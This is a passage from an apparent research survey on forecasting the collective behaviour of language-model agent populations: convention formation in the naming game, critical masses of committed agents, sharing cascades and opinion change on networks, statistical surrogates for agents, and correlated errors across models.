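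Some groups never agreed on a word. For Llama with "less" and "more", both consensus states are unstable, and large groups kept using both words. Large Llama groups also often failed to agree on "old" or "young", for which neither consensus was clearly stable. Smaller groups did reach consensus on these pairs, probably because a few agents can all use the same word for a while by chance, and the simulation stopped once 98% of recent meetings had succeeded. Someone who tested only small groups would therefore have expected large ones to agree too. A few runs of small Qwen groups also failed to agree on "husband" or "wife".

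The study compared separate groups of different sizes rather than following one group as it grew. This matters when both conventions are stable. Suppose ten GPT-4o agents happen to settle on "White", and the operator then adds new agents a few at a time. Each newcomer would mostly meet agents that use "White" and would probably adopt it. The population could then reach 10,000 still using "White", although 10,000 agents starting together would choose "African".

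### How many committed agents can overturn a convention

Once a convention is in place, agents committed to an alternative can sometimes overturn it. The *critical mass* is the smallest share of committed agents that can do so. Each committed agent causes mismatches, which enter its partners' memories. Below the critical mass, most partners return to the convention after later matches. Once it is reached, enough partners switch to cause further mismatches for others, and the change spreads.

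A simplified agent shows how strongly the threshold depends on individual behaviour. Suppose each ordinary agent switches to the alternative when at least three of its last five partners used it, and otherwise keeps to the convention. If a share c of the population is committed and p is the share of all agents using the alternative, a large population can settle only where

p = c + (1 − c)f(p),

where f(p) is the probability that at least three of five random partners use the alternative. For small c there is a solution with p well below one half, so the convention survives. That solution disappears when c exceeds about 17%, and everyone then switches. If two partners out of five are enough to make an agent switch, the critical mass falls to about 3%. If it takes four, the critical mass rises to about 40%.

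Real models also react differently to the two words, so the critical mass depends on which word is already in use. Ashery and colleagues started groups in full agreement on Q or M and added agents that always used the other. They call M the stronger convention because groups starting with empty memories chose it more often.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
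|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents, as expected if consensus on Q is unstable. Claude groups, which had shown the weakest collective bias, needed the same number of committed agents to switch conventions in either direction.

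The researchers compare these figures with a critical mass of 25% in similar experiments with people. Claude's 21% is close to that, but the other models' figures differ enough to make the human figure a poor guide. The percentages are rough, since one agent is about 4% of a group of 24 and each result comes from only ten runs. Llama 3's result comes from three runs, and its agents remembered only three meetings. For the models other than Llama 3, the committed agents had 30 rounds to succeed, and fewer agents might have succeeded with more time.

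### Whether the models already knew the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the experiments of Ashery and colleagues do not show conventions arising spontaneously. They object first that the code makes agreement trivial, because agents that match keep only the matched word in their list of options. They also object that the results may reflect *data leakage*, meaning that the models' training data may have included descriptions of such games and the models may be reproducing the known result.

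To test the second objection, Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models and asked what the game resembled, what to do after a match and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful word. Many, though fewer, predicted that players would converge on one choice. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the words would help, since models could still recognise the game's structure. They suggest using an entirely new game or examining the models' internal workings.

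In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend the rule for matched words as a standard part of the naming game and add that the rule cannot explain collective bias because it treats both words alike. The later study by Flint and colleagues gives a fuller answer to the objection, since its simulated agents remember their last five meetings whether or not the words matched, and most groups still agree.

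On data leakage, the reply points out that the models believed they were playing against one partner. They recommended staying with the first successful word, which would stop a population from agreeing because different pairs would stay with different words. Prior knowledge of the game also would not tell the agents which of two equivalent words to choose. The reply also cites the groups that switched to a committed minority's word, and the Llama 3.1 groups that abandoned Q unprompted, as evidence that the agents were not following a memorised script.

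This is a good case against a memorised outcome, but it does not rule out a more general influence of training. A model could have learned from accounts of coordination games to adapt to what its partners do. That habit would be enough to produce agreement and to let a committed minority win. Barrie and Törnberg have therefore shown that agreement alone is weak evidence that the models invented a way to coordinate. Their objection does not explain why Llama groups choose M, or why the outcome becomes certain with two agents for one pair of words but takes 10,000 for another.

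The source of the agents' behaviour makes little difference when forecasting the same agents in the same game, because the stored probabilities already include whatever the model learned in training. The source matters more when the results are used as evidence about people, or when a task does not resemble any published game, because a learned habit of coordinating might not apply there.

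## Predicting spread and opinion change on networks

On a social media platform, an agent sees posts from the accounts it follows rather than from the whole population, and it sees the same accounts every day. The links between agents and the accounts they follow form a *network*. An agent's *degree* is the number of links it has, and a *hub* is an agent with an unusually high degree. A forecaster has to know who each agent's contacts are as well as how agents respond to them.

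### Measuring an agent that sees only its contacts

A *cascade* is a chain reaction in which each agent that shares a post may lead its contacts to share it too. Baumann and Starnini studied cascades among 1,000 agents running Mistral 7B, a small open model. They prompted each agent to act as a user who wants to maximise engagement, showed it a post, and told it that m of the k accounts it follows supported the post. The agent answered yes or no. Its response function f(m, k) is the probability that it answers yes.

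Whether an agent shared a post depended on more than the fraction of its contacts that had shared it. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared, the agent shared at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about six of them (30%) had, while an agent with 152 contacts did so once about 15 (10%) had. Threshold models usually assume that agents act once a fixed fraction or a fixed number of their contacts have, but these agents followed neither rule.

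The content of the post mattered most to agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post defending gun ownership, the agent passed it on 82% of the time. In the same situation, agents passed on each of the other three posts, two on migration and one on defunding the police, at most 23% of the time.

### From single decisions to a cascade

An agent that declines a post gets another chance whenever one more of its contacts shares it. Suppose it shares with probability 0.2 when one contact has shared and 0.4 when two have. It declines both times with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so by the time two contacts have shared, the probability that it has shared too is 0.52. In general,

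F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each decision is independent of the earlier ones. That was true here because the agents did not remember having declined.

A version of mean-field theory for networks then gives the size of the cascade. Let ρ₀ be the share of agents that post at the start (the *seeds*), and let q be the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that has shared. Then

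q = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀)A(q),

where A(q) is the probability that an agent at the end of a link shares because of its other contacts. To find A(q), the forecaster averages F over the number of those contacts that have shared, and then over degrees. Hubs count for more in this average because more links lead to them. Starting from q = 0 and substituting repeatedly gives the answer.

For example, if every agent has three contacts, the agent at the end of a link has two other contacts, so A(q) = 2q(1 − q)F(1, 3) + q²F(2, 3). With F(1, 3) = 0.2 and F(2, 3) = 0.52, as above, and 10% of agents as seeds, q settles at 0.16 and the cascade stops at about 19% of the population.

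Whether a cascade can grow from a few seeds depends mostly on f(1, k). Each new sharer reaches k − 1 fresh contacts, so the post spreads if (k − 1) × f(1, k) is greater than 1. With three contacts each, this product would be 1.64 for the gun post but no more than 0.46 for the others. On a random network where agents averaged two contacts, the measured responses implied that the gun post would jump to about 73% of agents from a seed of only 1.6%, while the others would grow gradually with the number of seeds.

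To test the predictions, Baumann and Starnini ran full simulations in which the language model made every decision. They used the sparse network just described, a random network with an average of five contacts, and a network with hubs and an average of nearly six contacts. The predictions were close for both the final size of the cascade and its tipping point, the share of seeds at which it reaches at least half the agents. On the network with hubs, the tipping point ranged from 5.6% to 14.7% depending on the post. The predictions were least accurate for the police post, which spread a little earlier than predicted. For that post, a cruder prediction that ignored degree was closer on both random networks.

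The simulated agents received exactly the prompts used in the measurement and had no memory, which makes this success less impressive. The more useful result is how large the error is when a forecast leaves out the number of contacts.

### Why no correction factor can replace the measurement

Forecasts can be poor when they use the same sharing curve for every agent. Baumann and Starnini averaged their measurements over all the degrees in a network to get one curve for the probability that an agent shares a post, given the fraction of its contacts who have shared it. On the network with hubs, forecasts of the final proportion of agents who shared the post were then off by 0.17 to 0.38 on average, depending on the post.

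Part of the problem was that the forecast used a plain average over degrees, which counts each degree once regardless of how many agents have it. Only 11% of agents on that network had ten or more contacts, but their degrees made up 94% of the average. Well-connected agents share a post when a smaller fraction of their contacts have shared it, so the forecast predicted that posts would spread widely from almost no seeds. Weighting each degree by the number of agents that have it is an obvious improvement, but even then the error was at least 0.029 for every post and network.

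Measuring the response in one large group, as De Marzo and colleagues did for their fully connected populations, also fails on these networks. Baumann and Starnini tried it with the response of an agent that has 155 contacts. Posts spread widely on every network from the smallest seed when they applied this response by the fraction of contacts who had shared a post, but hardly spread at all when they applied it by the number.

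Multiplying the averaged forecast by a correction for the network does not work either. A cascade passes through only some combinations of m and k, and an error in the response matters only at those combinations. For small errors,

error in final share ≈ Σ W(m, k) × [F(m, k) − F̄(m, k)],

where F̄ comes from the averaged curve and the weight W reflects how often the cascade produces each combination and how much further spread follows. On the five-contact network, three posts had almost the same overall dependence on degree, yet the errors were 0.037, 0.073 and 0.113.

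Averaging usually predicted too much spread, but on the sparsest network it underestimated the gun post's spread by up to 50 percentage points. When one contact in three was sharing, the averaged curve gave a probability of 0.45 instead of the measured 0.82. Errors also grow near a tipping point. If each extra active link activates 0.9 further links, the total error is ten times the initial error.

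Averaging does no harm when all agents have the same degree. Otherwise the forecaster has to measure responses at each degree separately. The number of queries then rises with the square of the largest degree, because an agent with k contacts can see k different numbers of sharers. The two million queries per post covered degrees up to 155, so at the same rate, reaching 1,550 would take about 200 million. Measuring only some degrees and estimating the rest from nearby ones would take fewer queries, but nobody knows whether the responses are regular enough for this to work. However, one set of measurements can be reused for every network whose degrees it covers.

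The evidence comes from one small model, one prompt and four posts. The networks were artificial and had few tight circles in which an agent's contacts follow one another. The theory is less accurate where such circles are common. Agents with memory would need a different formula for F, since declining once might make them more likely to decline again.

### Forecasting opinions that can change back

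Sharing a post is irreversible in these simulations, but agents in a discussion can change their minds repeatedly. El and colleagues simulated 9,600 communities of 32 agents, in which each agent had a fixed set of friendly and unfriendly contacts. In every round, each agent sent its contacts a short message with its position and one reason, and received messages from friendly and unfriendly contacts in separate inboxes. Agents discussing politics had personal profiles, and those discussing mathematics had each seen the solution to a different problem.

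The researchers predicted each agent's next opinion with a logistic rule, which has the same S-shape as the tanh curve for the majority force:

P(+1) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), with h = g + (β₀ + β⁺)S₊ + (β₀ − β⁻)S₋.

S₊ is the sum of the friendly contacts' opinions, each +1 or −1, and S₋ is the same sum for unfriendly contacts. The number g is the agent's own leaning, estimated from its profile and the question. The three coupling strengths measure the pull of any contact (β₀), the extra pull of a friendly one (β⁺) and the push away from an unfriendly one (β⁻).

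For GPT-4o-mini on political statements, the fitted weight was 3.00 for a friendly contact and −0.47 for an unfriendly one. By this rule, an agent with no leaning whose only contact agrees with the statement will agree 95% of the time if the contact is friendly and 38% of the time if it is unfriendly. But in six of the eight combinations of model and question type, the weight for unfriendly contacts was positive, so agents moved toward the opinions of unfriendly contacts too, though less strongly. This helps explain why communities tended to reach consensus instead of staying divided.

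The table compares this rule with simpler ones by *balanced accuracy*, which gives equal weight to agents that change their opinion and agents that keep it. A rule therefore cannot score well just by predicting no change. Guessing scores 50%. The ranges cover four small models and both kinds of question.

| What the rule uses | One round ahead | From the start, over eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's last known opinion | 50% | 53–65% |
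| Its profile and the question only | 45–61% | 45–61% |
| Its leaning and the average opinion of the whole group | 54–74% | 55–68% |
| Its leaning and its contacts, with one coupling strength | 50–78% | 48–69% |
| Its leaning and its contacts, with three coupling strengths | 75–86% | 61–77% |

Knowing who talks to whom and on what terms clearly helps predict the next round. Over eight rounds, the advantage shrinks as errors build up. For Gemma and Llama on mathematics questions, the full rule beat the group average by less than half a point on random networks left out of the fitting. It worked better for GPT-4o-mini, where a rule fitted to random networks also predicted the next round on grids and other unfamiliar layouts with 85% to 98% accuracy.

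The rule also leaves out the reasons agents give one another. El and colleagues fitted separate influence strengths for contacts with right and wrong answers to mathematics questions. In all four models, friendly contacts had more influence when their answer was correct. Presumably those contacts gave better arguments, though the fit cannot confirm that.

Part of the remaining error is unavoidable because identical setups often led to different outcomes. The researchers ran each community four times with the same profiles, question and network, and one run might keep its initial majority while another overturned it. They therefore also tested how well the rule predicted the share of communities ending in each way. The predicted shares were off by an average of about three percentage points for mathematics and five for politics, although the rule overestimated how often individual agents kept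 switching sides.

### How the network affects conventions

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* applies the stored choice probabilities that Flint and colleagues extracted for the naming game to agents that can meet only their contacts. For three of the four models, agents in sparser networks took longer to agree. Qwen agents with four contacts each took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long as agents that could meet anyone, depending on the words. With 16 contacts each, they took at most 1.8 times as long. Llama agents followed no consistent pattern.

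The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, the same word won most runs on every network. One exception was GPT-4o choosing between "she" and "he". With 100,000 agents, every run settled on "she" when any agent could meet any other, but on "he" when each agent had four contacts. The reversal became more reliable in larger populations, so luck does not explain it.

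A network can also produce agreement that would not otherwise occur. Large Llama populations never agreed on "old" or "young" when everyone could meet, but always did when each agent had four fixed contacts. The agreement disappeared when the contacts were reshuffled before every meeting, even though each agent still had four. Agents that keep meeting the same partners develop similar memories. A mean-field calculation that treats every partner as a random draw leaves this out, so here it would wrongly predict no agreement.

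Position matters even more when a committed minority tries to overturn a convention. On the most uneven network, with 10,000 agents, the median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when the researchers placed them at random and 35% when they had the fewest contacts. Each meeting starts from a random link, so an agent with 55 contacts takes part in about 13 meetings per round, and one with four contacts in fewer than one. A committed hub's choice therefore enters far more agents' memories. On a network where agents had more equal numbers of contacts, the three figures were 6%, 13% and 15%.

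The models differed widely around these medians. With committed agents placed at random, GPT-4o and Phi-4 populations were easier to overturn on sparse networks than when everyone could meet. The reverse was true for Llama's preferred words, with a median of 31% on the four-contact network and 24% when everyone could meet.

### When agents choose their own contacts

Agents on a real platform can drop contacts and find new ones, so their opinions can shape the network as well as be shaped by it. Piao, Lu and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 GPT-3.5 agents in *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* (2026). Each agent began with a position on a five-point left-right scale, and 40% started neutral. In every round, an agent decided whether to keep talking to a contact or meet a random new agent, then wrote a message to persuade its partner. Agents updated their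 positions after reading the messages they received.

When the agents could choose whom to talk to, the share of neutral agents fell to 22.5% on party preference, 5.1% on abortion bans and 0.4% on gun control, and the rest split into two camps. By the end, 49% to 88% of interactions were between agents with similar opinions. When the researchers gave the same agents a random or unchanging network instead, one camp came to dominate.

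The left-leaning camp was larger at first, partly because right-leaning agents more often contradicted their assigned position. After the researchers told agents to check their messages and rewrite inconsistent ones, the camps became about equal in size, but the population still polarized. The model's bias had affected the size of the camps but not whether they formed. The direction of such a bias varies between experiments. In El and colleagues' political discussions, three of the four models drifted to the right.

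In round 35 of the party-preference simulation, after the camps had formed, Piao and colleagues changed the network so that agents interacted at random. Polarization (the average distance from neutral) fell only slightly over the next five rounds, though this may be too few to show the full effect of new contacts. Telling agents to be open-minded reduced polarization by 11.8%, and adding influential neutral accounts reduced it by 8.8%. The researchers report similar polarization with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. However, the prompts asked agents to persuade one another, which may have encouraged them to take sides, and agents with other instructions might behave differently.

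### Populations of mixed models

Most of these populations consist of copies of one model. When a population includes different models, a forecaster also needs to know how each responds to the others. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models in pairs on three tasks, such as deciding whether a text was sarcastic. Each model first answered alone. The researchers then showed one model, the listener, the other's opposing answer and explanation, and asked it to decide again. They scored influence from 0 (no change) to 1 (the listener always switched).

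Most scores were above 0.5, and average scores varied more across listeners (standard deviation 0.19) than across speakers (0.10). Testing a model alone gave a misleading picture of how much other models would influence its answers. Gemma 27B, for example, gave the same answer every time for 99.95% of the sarcasm texts when tested alone, yet its average score as a listener on that task was 0.89. Size was also a poor guide, since small Gemma and Llama models influenced their larger versions at least as much as the larger versions influenced them.

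Mixing models made some agents less open to influence and others more. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B was influenced less by other models than by a copy of itself, with scores 17% to 79% lower depending on the task, while Llama 70B's scores were 13% to 27% higher with other models. Results for populations of identical copies therefore do not show how a mixture will behave. A full set of measurements needs every ordered pair of speaker and listener, which is 49 pairs for seven models. Because the listener matters most, measuring how each model responds to a few varied speakers might be a reasonable shortcut.

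The contents of an agent's prompt can matter more than which partner it talks to. When Qwen 72B disagreed with Llama 70B about sarcasm, its score was 0.13 if the prompt included its own earlier answer and 0.76 if it did not. A forecaster therefore needs to know what each agent keeps in its context. Laustsen and colleagues tested only one exchange at a time, so their scores do not show how influence builds up over many rounds.

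El and colleagues followed a community of 32 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 running DeepSeek-V4-Flash over several rounds, and fitted the rule with three coupling strengths. On new questions, the rule's balanced accuracy was 80% to 82% one round ahead and 67% to 70% over the whole discussion, about as good as for communities of a single model. It predicted the agents of both models about equally well.

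## Deciding whether an average agent can stand in for the population

A single run with a thousand language-model agents can cost tens of dollars and take tens of hours, according to Itkin. Many forecasters therefore use a *surrogate*, a simple statistical rule that they fit to an agent's choices and run in the agent's place. The table of 1,365 probabilities for the naming game and the logistic rule for agents in discussions were both surrogates. Itkin proposes a way to predict, before running the simulation, whether a surrogate will work.

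### Building and testing a surrogate

The recipe has six main steps:

1. Find out what each agent perceives. All agents may see the same figure, such as an inflation rate, or each community may have its own feed, or each agent may see only its contacts. It also matters whether agents remember earlier events.
2. Replace the agents with coin tosses and see which aggregate outcomes still appear. Reject those, because they would appear whatever the agents did.
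3. Put a few hundred to a few thousand questions to the language model, using the simulation's own prompts and a range of situations, and record its choices.
4. Fit a surrogate with 2 to 12 parameters to those choices.
5. Simulate a population of surrogates at any size, which a laptop can do.
6. Compare the aggregate outcome with that of the original simulation.

For a simulated household, Itkin used two logistic rules, one for whether to work and one for how much to spend. Each has six weights: a constant, three for the household's own circumstances, one for the interest rate and one for a price signal. Itkin fitted the rules only to individual choices, not to the aggregate outcome, so the last step is a real test.

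Collecting 3,000 choices from a DeepSeek model cost $0.44, and about 2,000 were enough in this example. Surrogates with fewer than four inputs stayed inaccurate however many choices Itkin collected, so it is better to get the inputs right before buying more data.

### When the error shrinks and when it stays

If every agent sees the same signal, the error from using an average agent comes only from the random part of each agent's choice. If that part has a standard deviation of σ, the average over N independent agents has a standard deviation of σ/√N, so a population 100 times as large has a tenth of the error.

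When agents share a signal only within their community, adding members to each community eventually stops reducing the error. If one community's feed overstates inflation, all its members make the same mistake, so their errors do not cancel out. Adding communities does reduce the error, in proportion to one over the square root of their number. A forecaster can avoid the problem by calculating each community's behaviour separately. On a social platform, the recommendation algorithm largely determines whether a signal is shared by everyone or only within a community, because it can show everyone the same list of popular posts or give each community its own.

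When agents see only their contacts, the error depends on the network. Itkin tested this on Smallville, a simulated town of 25 language-model agents in which news of a party reached 13 of them. The news reached about 11 agents when surrogates talked only to acquaintances, and all 25 when they talked to everyone. But Itkin did not have the town's real network, and the first figure ranged from about 7 to 19 depending on how many acquaintances each agent had.

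Even private, independent mistakes by agents can bias the surrogate's prediction if the agents' response to a signal is curved. Suppose an agent works with probability 0.80 when it reads a price signal correctly, 0.70 when it reads it too low, and 0.88 when it reads it too high by the same amount. If half the agents err in each direction, 79% of them work. The average reading is correct, so the surrogate predicts 80%. This gap of one percentage point is the same for any population size.

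Itkin calculates the population size beyond which more agents hardly improve the forecast:

N* = v/m².

Here m is the average change in an agent's response caused by misreading (not the average opinion, as in earlier formulas), and v is the variance of that change across agents. Chance differences between agents add an error of about √(v/N), which shrinks as N grows, while the error m stays the same. The two errors are equal when N = N*. In the example, m is −0.01 and v is 0.09² = 0.0081, so N* is 81. A forecast for 10,000 of these agents would be hardly more accurate than one for a few hundred.

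To test the theory, Itkin fitted surrogates to a DeepSeek model's choices, gave them signals with errors of each kind, and recorded five predictions for each decision. All five held for spending, where the response was nearly linear and N* was about 25,000. Two failed for work, where the response flattened sharply and N* was about 29. One was that private misreadings would cancel out, but the error stayed at 0.018 from 100 to 3,200 agents. The other was that going from 5 to 80 communities would cut the error to a quarter, but it fell by only about half.

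Curvature explains both failures. The fitted response implies a fixed error of 0.018 and a reduction by a factor of 2.0, close to the measured factor of 1.93. Itkin worked out this explanation only after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. The estimate of 29 for N* is also rough, since reading N* directly from the simulated errors gave about 140.

Itkin repeated the test with 13 sets of choices from models by five companies. In 12, the error shrank when all agents saw the same signal, stopped shrinking when communities had their own signals, and fell again when the surrogate treated each community separately. The exception was GPT-4o mini, where treating communities separately helped less than predicted. Private mistakes cancelled out for some models but not others. What agents perceive therefore seems to determine the general pattern, but a forecaster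 has to measure the curvature for each model.

These tests show how well a simple average represents a population of surrogates, but they do not check the surrogates against a large population of language models. Ignoring memory can cause further errors. When Itkin measured how a DeepSeek agent updated an attitude, past interactions carried about half as much weight as the current one. A surrogate that responds only to the current interaction would miss the influence of earlier ones.

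### What EconAgent tests

The example Itkin studied most closely is the simulated economy in *EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023), in which 100 agents running GPT-3.5 acted as households for 20 simulated years. Each month, every household reported how willing it was to work and what share of its money it wanted to spend. The simulation calculated output from hours worked. It raised wages and prices when demand for goods exceeded supply and lowered them when demand fell short.

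Li and colleagues checked the simulated economy against Okun's law, under which output grows more slowly when unemployment is rising, and the Phillips curve, under which wages rise faster when unemployment is low. Both relations should give negative correlations, and the simulation produced −0.918 for Okun's law and −0.619 for the Phillips curve. When households followed simpler rules from earlier models, the Phillips correlation had the wrong sign.

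The Okun result is not evidence that the agents behave realistically. Output in this economy depends almost entirely on how many households work, so higher unemployment means lower output by definition. When Itkin had every household decide by tossing a coin, the correlation was −0.998, stronger than with the language model.

The Phillips relation does reflect behaviour, because wages in the simulation depend on demand for goods rather than directly on employment. Itkin's surrogate gave −0.569, close to the published value. But Itkin fitted this surrogate to a hand-written rule, under which households work more when prices rise, rather than to a language model. The match therefore shows that such behaviour is enough to produce the relation, but not that GPT-3.5 households behaved that way.

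Surrogates fitted to real DeepSeek choices gave less consistent results:

| Phillips correlation with 100 households | Plain description of inflation | Emphatic description of inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | −0.43 | +0.04 |
| Model reasons before answering | −0.73 | −0.66 |

Two related models gave correlations of −0.78 and −0.84 with reasoning. The method recovered the direction of the relation when the model reasoned first, but the strength of the relation depended on the model and the prompt. It also depended on population size. With the hand-written rule, the correlation went from −0.29 with 20 households to −0.86 with 500, so a forecaster comparing a surrogate population with the original should use the same size for both.

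Li and colleagues explain the Phillips relation differently. They found that households spent a smaller share of their money in the year with the highest unemployment, and one agent, when asked, gave falling income as its reason. Itkin varied the possible mechanisms one at a time and found that changes in spending produced correlations no stronger than about −0.43, whereas changes in willingness to work produced correlations as strong as −0.80. These tests are better evidence than an agent's account of its own choices. But Itkin used a rebuilt version of the economy and did not run GPT-3.5, so what drove the original households remains uncertain.

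Some aggregate outcomes depend on the environment as much as on the agents. Itkin also fitted surrogate traders that followed trends and copied others, as the original traders did, but their market lacked the original simulation's extreme price swings. The swings appeared only when Itkin increased the effect of each trade on the price. That effect is a property of the market, so questioning the traders would not reveal it.

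### How many independent agents a population contains

Random errors cancel out in a large population only if they are independent, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two agents, and σ² the variance of one agent's error. The average error of N agents has the variance

(1/N²) × [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] = σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N.

The first term in the brackets on the left comes from the N individual errors and the second from the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of agents. The *effective number of agents* is the number of independent agents whose average would vary as much. Their average would have a variance of σ² divided by that number, so

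effective number = N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

The survey statistician Leslie Kish used the same correction for interviews with neighbours, who tend to give similar answers. For large N, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so a million agents with a correlation ρ of 0.01 count as about 100 independent agents.

| Correlation ρ | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
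| 0.001 | 91 | 500 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The effective number describes how much an average varies, and it can mislead when the outcome is a majority vote. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers agents that all copy one common answer with a small probability and otherwise answer independently. If that probability is 1% and each agent is right 60% of the time, the correlation is 0.01 and a million agents have an effective number of about 100. A majority of 100 independent agents would be right about 98% of the time. But the majority of the million agents is right 99.6% of the time, because in 99% of cases they answer independently and their majority is almost certain to be correct. In the remaining 1% they all give the same answer, which is wrong 40% of the time. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether agents share a slight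 tendency all the time or occasionally all fail together.

### Where the correlation comes from

Copies of a model share its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, so they all share its false beliefs. The same would be true of copies of one emulated person. If agents also share a prompt, an ambiguous instruction can mislead them all in the same way. An update can change every copy within a day, as happened with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

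Agents can also make the same mistake because they read the same information. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market in which language-model traders normally kept the price closer to an asset's true value than random traders did. The researchers then gave every trader eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. In markets with only language-model traders, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The comments also told the traders to use the lower value, so the test shows the possible effect of coordinated deception rather than of ordinary news.

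Discussion adds to the correlation between agents' answers. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested teams of up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On difficult multiple-choice questions, the correlation was already about 0.97 before the copies exchanged any messages, and 30 debating copies counted as about 1.2. On mathematical word problems, the correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.78 after discussion. There, 30 copies counted as about 1.8 if they saw one another's answers and about 6 if each only reconsidered its own. Results from teams of up to five predicted those for large teams with an average error of no more than 12%, so a small pilot may be enough. Mixing three model families raised the limit on how many agents a team could count as.

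These figures measure how varied the answers are, not whether the errors are independent. Copies of an accurate model agree mainly because they are right. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore calculates the correlation between a model's judgements of whether answers are right separately for correct and incorrect answers. Two reasoning models' judgements appeared much more strongly correlated than those of the other models when all answers were pooled, but the difference disappeared in the separate calculations.

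### How alike different models are

Using models from several companies adds less variety to a population than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a harder set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

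In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would count as only 2.6. The majority was right 72% of the time, the same as the best single model. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Changing the wording of the prompt or the sampling temperature made almost no difference. By a rougher estimate, ten human judges counted as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

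Trading decisions gave a similar result. Ross and colleagues presented seven models with 64 market situations and examined the part of each decision that the gap between price and true value did not explain. The variance of that part was 0.021, and averaging over any number of such models could not reduce it below 0.010, which is about what averaging two independent models would achieve. More capable models were more strongly correlated.

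*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found between people. But this measure can be high without any shared reasoning. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, because they would make the same error on every question.

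Test questions that differ in difficulty cause a similar problem. Two students who answer the easy questions correctly and get the hard ones wrong will make many of the same mistakes without copying. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the questions that Kim and colleagues had used and allowed for how hard each question was and how tempting each wrong answer was. Much of the correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

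However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they included only OpenAI models, those models seemed almost uncorrelated, because any question they all failed counted as hard. The correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies. Kohli instead measured difficulty by how much 100 people disagreed about each question, and this explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main set. Apparently, many of the questions that models fail together are not ones people disagree about.

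Which correlation a forecaster should use depends on whether they know in advance how hard the task is for the agents. If they don't, they should use the full correlation, because shared failures on hard tasks make the outcome just as uncertain as any other shared error. If they do, they should use only the correlation that remains after accounting for difficulty.

### What happens when everyone uses the same algorithm

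Reliance on a single algorithm, or *algorithmic monoculture*, can also make decisions worse on average. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two firms that each hire one person, in random order, from the same candidates. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a shared algorithm that ranks candidates somewhat more accurately. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, both firms may choose the algorithm even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

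Two firms can make worse hiring decisions when both use the same algorithm, for two reasons. First, the second firm to hire takes the next name on the same list instead of getting a fresh judgement, so a mistake in the list affects both firms. Second, a firm with a better ranking more often takes the best candidate, which leaves a weaker field for its competitor. Each firm considers only its own gain from the algorithm and ignores this harm to the other. The problem disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, but a test with one user cannot show whether decisions will improve once everybody adopts the same model.

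Critics also fear that every firm will reject the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Part of this difference would remain even if the rankings were good, because they would all place unsuitable applicants near the bottom.

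In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that the number of people without a job depends mainly on the number of jobs. If the number of jobs is fixed, using one algorithm changes who gets hired but not how many. They accept that a single algorithm wastes information that several different ones would provide, but show that one algorithm combining all the others could do at least as well as using them separately. They are unsure whether this is practical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the total loss in a related hiring market and likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare. The average loss may therefore be modest, but a serious flaw in a shared algorithm would still affect every user at once.

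### When a fitted response stops applying

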